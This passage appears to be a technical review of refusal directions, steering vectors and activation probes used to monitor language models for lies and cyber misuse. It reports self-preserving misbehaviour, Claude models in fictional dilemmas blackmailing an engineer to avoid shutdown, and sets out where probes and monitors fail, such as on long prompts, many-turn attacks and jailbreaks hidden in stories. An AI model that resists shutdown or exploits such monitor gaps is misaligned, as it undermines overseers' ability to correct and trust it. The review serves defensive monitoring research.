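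The structure can also depend on who rates the conversations. In the second study, people saw only a modest difference in Excitement between the two chatbots, with averages of 3.9 and 3.5 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 rated the larger pool from which these conversations came and gave averages of 4.9 and 2.8. To connect the two approaches, researchers could steer a model with the agreement vector and the praise vector in turn and have people rate the resulting conversations. If each vector mainly changed the ratings for its own factor, the division inside the model would correspond to one that readers notice.

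## Different refusal directions with the same effect

Researchers have found refusal directions that are as far apart as the sycophancy vectors for agreement and praise. Unlike those vectors, which had different effects, the refusal directions have nearly the same effect on whether a model refuses.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and warned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. But models also decline harmless requests, such as transcribing a recording they can't hear.

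### Directions for eleven sets of requests

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests from four benchmarks. Six sets contain unsafe or sensitive requests, including requests for hate speech, help with crimes and advice that calls for a professional. Two contain requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human, and two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

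Each direction is the average activation for 32 requests from the set minus the average for 32 harmless requests that call for an ordinary answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. A clustering algorithm put the six unsafe sets and XSTest in one group and the other four sets in another. Since such algorithms return groups from any data, the averages of the published cosines are more informative:

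| Pairs of directions | Average cosine | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the safety group | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Both from the abilities and missing-information group | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| One from each group | 0.42 | -0.06 | 0.72 |

The groups broadly follow the reason for refusing. All four sets in the second group come from one benchmark, but that benchmark's set of unsafe requests falls in the safety group.

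### Noise and the choice of harmless requests

Averages over 32 examples are noisy, and noise lowers cosines. If $r_A$ is the cosine between two independent estimates of direction $A$, and $r_B$ is the same for direction $B$, then approximately

$$\text{measured cosine} = \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

If $r_A$ and $r_B$ were both 0.5, two sets with the same true direction would have a measured cosine of 0.5, so noise alone could explain the result.

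Joad and colleagues checked this by drawing repeated samples of 32 requests from the same set. Directions from the same set had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other. But four of the sets have fewer than 64 requests, so any two samples overlap and share some of their noise. For example, two random samples from the 48 requests for professional advice have about 21 requests in common. Correcting for that overlap would lower that set's average cosine from 0.98 to roughly 0.93. Even if both sets in a pair had an average that low, a measured cosine of 0.5 would mean a true cosine of only 0.54.

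The source of the requests matters more. Joad and colleagues estimated the refusal direction by contrasting refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones in XSTest. Its cosine with the direction from the same contrast in a larger pool was about 0.70. Cosines of around 0.7 between safety-related sets from different benchmarks are therefore no reason to divide refusal further.

Using the same harmless requests for every direction can make the directions look too similar. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average activation of the same harmless pool, so they share whatever distinguishes that pool. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for two kinds of refused request and (0, 0, 1) for the harmless pool. Subtracting the harmless average gives (1, 0, -1) and (0, 1, -1), which have a cosine of 0.5 even though the two original averages have a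 cosine of 0. A typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

Showing that some directions differ is easier. The directions for incomplete requests and for requests that treat the model as human have a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Noise can't explain this difference, and neither can a change of benchmark, since both types of request come from the same benchmark and use the same pool of harmless prompts.

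*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a shared part. It uses 213 groups of four requests on the same topic. In each group, one request asks about something that doesn't exist or that nobody can verify, another asks for something unsafe or private, and the other two are their harmless counterparts. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, with 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B. These figures come from the layer where the cosine is highest, and the harmless counterparts resemble each other, which could add to the overlap. But the cosines are well above the 0.5 in the example with a common harmless average.

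Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86 percent accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, while a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would give 50 percent. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds share. These scores are accuracies rather than AUROCs, so a badly placed threshold could also explain the difference.

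### Similar refusal rates in different words

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects by adding each one to a model's activations while the model responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse about 90 percent or more of both kinds. Most directions had the same effect on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The main exception was the direction derived from incomplete requests, which made Llama refuse about two thirds of the requests and Qwen only about half.

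The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as human made it cite its own limits in all 25 sampled refusals, although the requests were harmful. The direction from incomplete requests usually made it say the request was unclear. For instance, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand. All seven directions in the safety group mostly led it to cite harm, ethics or the law. The link between the type of request a direction came from and the reason given was weaker in the other two models, where the direction from requests that treat the model as human most often led them to cite safety.

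Topic could explain some of these differences, so Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to keep the topic but prompt a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. When they rewrote unsafe requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. For the other five rewrites, the number of refusals of the intended kind changed by at most 7. The evidence that directions follow the reason for refusing rather than the topic therefore comes mostly from one case.

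In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how refusal directions and random directions change the wording of refusals. They asked Gemma 2 9B about its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to reveal, and added a direction computed from harmful requests. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but terms about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same length, the rate was at most 2.2. A direction computed from questions about the model itself had a much smaller effect on the wording of refusals to harmful requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because each test used only ten prompts and the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide".

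### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions can have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. It has to reproduce the activation accurately with as few active features as possible, which tends to make the features interpretable. For example, an activation might become 3 times a feature for violence plus 2 times a feature for questions, with almost all the others at zero. Two refusal directions could then be different mixtures that share some features.

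The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features per layer. For each of 11 sets of requests, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered, then kept the top 1,000. In a middle layer, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, and only about 280 others appeared on any list. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core surrounded by features for particular subjects or styles of refusal, including ones for drawing pictures, anonymous threats and exact predictions of the future.

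The core may be much smaller than 893 features. The dictionary that Khindkar and Povarova used, from the same collection, has only about 91 active features per activation. If fewer than 1,000 features are more active on refused requests, the rest of each list consists of tied features, many of them never active. Software that breaks ties in a fixed order would then put many of the same features on all 11 lists. Joad and colleagues don't report the number of ties.

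Their shorter lists are more convincing. Adding a direction built from just ten top features per set again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had a much weaker effect. They also list seven features that recur across different kinds of request. Even these may not have a single meaning. GPT-4 labeled the features from the requests that activated them most, and its labels changed with the data. For example, it linked one feature to harmful public messages in the mixed data, but to unsupported media in requests beyond the model's abilities.

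### What strong steering can hide

Differences between the directions are easier to see at lower strengths. These are average refusal rates in Gemma 2 9B, in percent, calculated from the published results for each direction:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests, safety group | Harmful requests, other group | Harmless requests, safety group | Harmless requests, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
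| Lowest | 95 | 93 | 24 | 22 |
| Second | 98 | 94 | 65 | 39 |
| Third | 100 | 97 | 99 | 63 |
| Highest | 100 | 99 | 100 | 93 |

Joad and colleagues chose the test requests so that the unsteered model had refused half of each kind. They don't explain why the model refuses less than half of the harmless requests at the lowest steering strength, so it is safer to compare the directions with one another than with the unsteered model.

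At the third strength, the safety directions make the model refuse nearly all harmless requests, while the other directions make it refuse fewer than two thirds. The gap almost disappears at the highest strength, so strong steering hides a difference between the two groups.

The directions may differ only in potency. At the third strength, directions from the abilities and missing-information group give about the same rates as the safety directions at the second: 97 and 63 percent compared with 98 and 65. We would expect this if all the directions push activations along a common axis and some lie closer to it than others. Even perpendicular directions can each have a component along such an axis, as in the earlier example with five truth vectors. But the harmful requests are a poor test of this explanation because their refusal rates are too close to 100 percent.

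The method of counting refusals can also hide differences. The classifier that Joad and colleagues used sometimes counts a request for clarification as a refusal, so "I don't understand" and "that is illegal" may both count as refusals. Strong steering can also make text incoherent. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a keyword-based refusal counter agreed with an independent judge on only 60 and 50 percent of replies at the two highest steering strengths. Joad and colleagues checked their classifier's labels by hand, which should reduce this problem.

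### One decision with several causes

In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions can make the model refuse almost everything, so refusal is close to one concept if that means having a common steering effect. But the shared effect doesn't establish a single cause, because unsafe, impossible and unclear requests could each activate a separate signal that feeds into the same decision. Son and colleagues propose that a model first decides to refuse and then specifies the reason. In the models they studied, the part of refusal specific to missing knowledge emerges mainly in the last layers.

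Steering vectors that point in different directions can act through the same later components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) computed refusal vectors by three methods in two small models. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects through later layers overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. All three methods used harmful and harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals of unclear requests use the same connections.

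Other results suggest that refusal has several causes. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that influence refusal but barely affect one another in the activations, and concluded that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the safety direction left some of the other refusals in place, which suggests more than one component. These findings are compatible with a shared final stage, because the signals can be separate before they reach it.

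Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one direction was enough to control refusals of unsafe requests, and that several different directions each worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as under an instruction to refuse everything. They computed the directions from requests in the safety case and from finished replies in the general case, which may explain part of the difference.

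The usual "refusal direction" may also partly represent harm, as Arditi and colleagues suspected. If it represented only the decision to refuse, it should closely match the direction that separates harmless requests the model refuses from harmless requests it answers. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.10 between the two. Noise can't explain such a low value, because repeated estimates of the second direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another. The usual direction doesn't represent only harm, though, since its cosine with the direction separating refused from answered harmful requests was 0.47.

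No one has tested whether each of the 11 directions works best on its own kind of request. Joad and colleagues used the same 200 requests for every direction and didn't separate the results by reason for refusing. Researchers could add a small amount of each direction while the model responds to borderline requests of each kind, and record the change in refusal rate for each pairing in an 11-by-11 table. If the mechanisms are separate, each direction should have its largest effect on its own kind of request. If there is only one mechanism, ranking the kinds of request by size of effect should give the same order for every direction, and the directions should differ only in overall strength.

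## Consequences for steering, probing and monitoring

Engineers can usually use a direction without settling whether the behavior is one concept in every sense. For a monitor, the important test is whether it works on subdomains left out of training, because real traffic will include cases that nobody labeled. For steering, the important test is to add the vector in each subdomain where the behavior should change and in some where it shouldn't, then check that it changes only where intended. Probe scores can't replace this test, because directions that classify well often steer poorly.

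Measuring how much the difference vectors scatter takes little compute, so it is a good first check. With 250 matched pairs, it requires 500 runs of the model and no generated text. If the vectors agree closely across varied prompts, a single vector is worth trying. Otherwise, comparing the averages of labeled subdomains can show whether the scatter is noise or reflects several concepts.

### One steering vector or several

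Suppose the shared part $s$ and the specific part $c_k$ both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The subdomain's own difference vector is $s + c_k$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its cosine with $s$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Whether that is close enough depends on what the model acts on. The table shows the effect of three steering vectors in subdomain $k$, all scaled to the same length, where 1 is the largest effect possible at that length:

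| The model acts on | Shared vector $s$ | Own vector $s + c_k$ | Another subdomain's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $s + c_k$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $c_k$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

If the model acts on the shared part, one vector is enough, and it works better than the subdomain's own vector. If the model acts on both parts, the shared vector must be 1.41 times as long to have the full effect. For small changes, the KL divergence on unrelated text grows with the square of the vector's length, so the longer vector causes about twice the disturbance, other things being equal. That may be acceptable for a mild correction. If the model acts only on the specific part, the shared vector won't work at any strength.

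In these cases, steering never moves a whole subdomain the wrong way. That happens only when the specific parts oppose each other, as they do for affirmative and negated statements. Suppose the shared part is (1, 0), the specific parts of two subdomains are (0, 2) and (0, -2), and the model acts on each subdomain's own difference vector. With equal numbers of pairs from both, the mean difference vector is (1, 0), which helps in both subdomains. If 80 percent of the pairs come from the first subdomain, the mean is (1, 1.2). Its dot product with the second subdomain's vector, (1, -2), is 1 - 2.4 = -1.4, so steering moves the second subdomain backwards. This happens whenever the first subdomain supplies more than 62.5 percent of the pairs. Balancing the data is therefore a simple precaution, but it doesn't help with single examples that move the wrong way because of noise.

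The alternative is to choose the vector for each input, as Abdullaev and colleagues do by blending the shifts of nearby clusters. With ten clusters and activations of 8,192 numbers, measuring the distances and blending the shifts adds roughly 160,000 multiplications per token, about 0.02 percent of the work in one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. The method also needs little storage. The 100 possible shifts between ten clusters of one class and ten of the other are differences between 20 cluster centers, so they span at most 19 dimensions. A variant that keeps only the main directions among the shifts performed about as well or better.

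The larger cost is data, because each local vector has fewer examples behind it. Take ten equally large subdomains with $S = 1$, $C = 1$ and $E = 6$. These are approximate cosines between an estimated vector and the subdomain's true difference vector:

| Matched pairs in total | One vector from all pairs | A separate vector per subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

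Splitting the data by subdomain makes the vectors slightly worse with 20 pairs but much better with 250, provided the system can identify an input's subdomain. Another subdomain's vector has a cosine of only 0.47 with the right one, so a system that picks a single vector has to pick correctly more than about 55 percent of the time to beat the pooled vector on average.

Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem because the weights in Abdullaev and colleagues' blend always add up to 1. A request unlike anything in the training data still gets a full shift, mostly from the nearest cluster. Each additional vector also needs its own check for side effects. One vector is a reasonable default until a test in separate subdomains shows that it fails in some of them.

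### What a probe's score supports

A probe's high score on one dataset supports a claim only about the subdomain that dataset covers. For example, it may show that the probe detects invented answers to trivia questions, but not that it detects dishonesty in general. The broader claim requires a list of the subdomains tested and a separate score for each one left out of training, because an average can hide a subdomain where the probe ranks honest answers as more dishonest than dishonest ones.

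Reports of probe results should also include the layer and the baselines. On the false denials of hazardous knowledge in Liars' Bench, the same kind of probe gave a reversed ranking at one layer and a good one at another, but a rule that only checked for a denial did nearly as well as the better probe.

Baselines can also show whether labels were worth collecting. Al Zami and colleagues compared two detectors for Llama on the benchmark's datasets other than the denials. One was a probe trained on all the datasets except the one being tested, and the other was a direction built from role-play, without any labeled lies. Both averaged about 0.92, so pooling labeled lies from other subdomains gave no advantage here over asking the model to play liars and honest people.

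AUROC alone doesn't show how useful a detector would be in practice. If the scores of honest and dishonest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that flags 1 percent of honest replies catches this share of lies:

| AUROC | Lies caught (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 83 |

Al Zami and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They set cutoffs that flagged 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers, and none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. Even these cutoffs required honest answers from the same dataset, which nobody has for an unfamiliar subdomain.

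*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets a good example by stating, for each dataset, whether the researchers used it to train the probes, to set the threshold or only for testing. They set thresholds on harmless prompts unrelated to coding and then measured false alarms on coding prompts, which tested the thresholds on a different kind of traffic. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and chose one by its validation score. The starting point with the best test score often did much better on the test data than the one they chose, so selecting it would have inflated the result.

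### A pooled detector or several specialized ones

Because deception takes different forms, Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to identify the kinds that concern them most and use a probe designed for each. They suggest specialized probes may work better than one universal detector. However, each added probe produces its own false alarms.

If eight independent detectors each flag 1 percent of honest replies, the share flagged by at least one is

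$$1 - 0.99^8 = 0.077$$

or 7.7 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each detector can flag only about 0.13 percent, which requires a higher threshold. A detector whose honest and dishonest scores are 4 standard deviations apart then catches 84 percent of its own kind of lie instead of 95. With a gap of 3 standard deviations, the share falls from 75 percent to 49. Real detectors aren't independent, and the more their false alarms coincide, the less they have to raise their thresholds.

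A pooled detector avoids this penalty but loses some of the signal. Suppose there are eight kinds of lie, each with a gap of 4 standard deviations along its own direction, and the pooled detector uses the average of the eight difference vectors. "Half shared" means that the shared part makes up half of each vector's squared length. With total false alarms held at 1 percent, the simple model gives these percentages of lies caught:

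| Design | Known kind, half shared | Known kind, nothing shared | New kind, half shared | New kind, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled detector | 75 | 18 | 63 | 1 |
| Eight specialized detectors | about 85 | 84 | about 50 | 1 |

The specialized detectors do better on known kinds of lie, while the pooled detector does better on a new kind that shares something with the known ones. The 18 percent figure is based on the assumption that all eight signals vary in every kind of reply. If each signal varies only in its own kind, a pooled detector can catch 95 percent of known lies even when those kinds have nothing in common.

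Neither design is sure to catch a kind of lie that nobody has collected. If that kind has nothing in common with the known kinds, both designs flag 1 percent of those lies, the same rate as for honest replies. If it has something in common with them, the designs may catch many, but nobody can measure how many without examples. The best available estimate comes from leaving out each known kind in turn and testing on it. Even that may be too optimistic, because the known kinds are the ones people thought of or managed to provoke.

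False alarms matter less when a flag leads to a review instead of a blocked reply. In the Gemini study's cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade sent about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Eight independent detectors, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, would send a similar share of honest replies, 7.7 percent, for review.

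But a cascade can miss unfamiliar lies in two ways. If the probe rates a kind of lie as more honest than honest statements, it may score those lies as clearly honest, and the cascade won't pass them to the language model. The language model may also lack the information it needs to detect a lie. As Al Zami and colleagues note, the best detector overall in Liars' Bench was a language model that read the transcripts, but it could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because a transcript doesn't show whether the model has that knowledge.

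### Probes built for deployment

Google has deployed activation probes in public versions of Gemini. They look for requests for help with cyberattacks, so they detect misuse and not lies, but the published tests cover several kinds of unfamiliar input. The table compares three probes with a language model prompted to do the same job. The first five columns give the percentage of attacks missed, and the last gives the percentage of harmless long prompts flagged:

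| Detector | Short attacks | Long prompts | Many turns | Known jailbreaks | New disguises | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 13.6 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 0.7 |

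Jailbreaks are tricks, such as adding a special suffix, that get a model to comply with a harmful request. To create the "new disguises", Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story.

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. Harmless long prompts, mostly computer code, had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, and a 1,000-token attack in a prompt of that length gets only about a thousandth of the weight. The failure is therefore not evidence about whether cyber misuse is one concept. The selected probe transforms each activation with a small neural network, then looks for the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. It missed only 3 percent of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

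Using the highest window score makes false alarms more likely again, because each window is another chance to exceed the threshold. No method was best on every kind of input. The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks of any kind, but it flagged 75 percent of harmless many-turn conversations about security. Another design flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

More training examples don't always solve the problem either. The training data included attacks spread over many turns, but the selected probe still missed 26 percent of new attacks of this kind. Training directly on long prompts did work for those prompts. An attention-based probe trained this way missed 1.3 percent of attacks, with about the same false alarm rate as the selected probe, but the training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

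*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as part of a defense against jailbreaks. The detectors' thresholds limited refusals to 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier model were closer to independent than those of two separate classifiers. If two detectors each miss 20 percent of attacks, 4 percent get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 20 percent when they always miss the same attacks. Combining different types of detector may therefore help more than adding another probe of the same type, though unfamiliar attacks could still defeat both.

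Reflection AI instead enlarged the training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on more than a million labeled chunks of conversation. The network reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token. At a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of difficult harmless conversations, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in new conversations. A language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent.

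Alfano and colleagues worked through two public catalogs of hacking techniques to create scenarios covering many subdomains. Developers of lie detectors have no equally detailed catalog, although Natarajan and colleagues started from a published list of deception types. The results from Alfano and colleagues are still limited as evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the test conversations seem to come from much the same sources as the training data. The researchers replayed attacks supplied by the security company Gray Swan and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, but Gray Swan had also supplied material for the scenarios. The researchers also left a chunk unlabeled when their labeling questions led to conflicting verdicts, so the 93.1 percent probably excludes many of the hardest cases.

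These probes may become more important as models become harder to monitor by reading what they write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. If a lie leaves no trace in the text, a second stage that reads the text could not reliably correct such a monitor's mistakes.

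### Whether training carries over

Developers who train a model against one kind of misbehavior also need to know whether the improvement extends to other kinds, and the evidence is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22 percent to about 1 percent at best, but did not improve results on separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises users about their own ethical dilemmas did equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved a broader assessment of the model's behavior. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) likewise found that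 training against failures such as deception and sycophancy carried over to new tests. However, the training targeted one failure at a time, so this is better evidence of transfer within a kind of failure than between kinds. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Earlier training may explain some of the difference, because *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on which documents a model was trained on beforehand. Even broad improvement would not show that the behaviors share one internal concept, since training can change many features at once.
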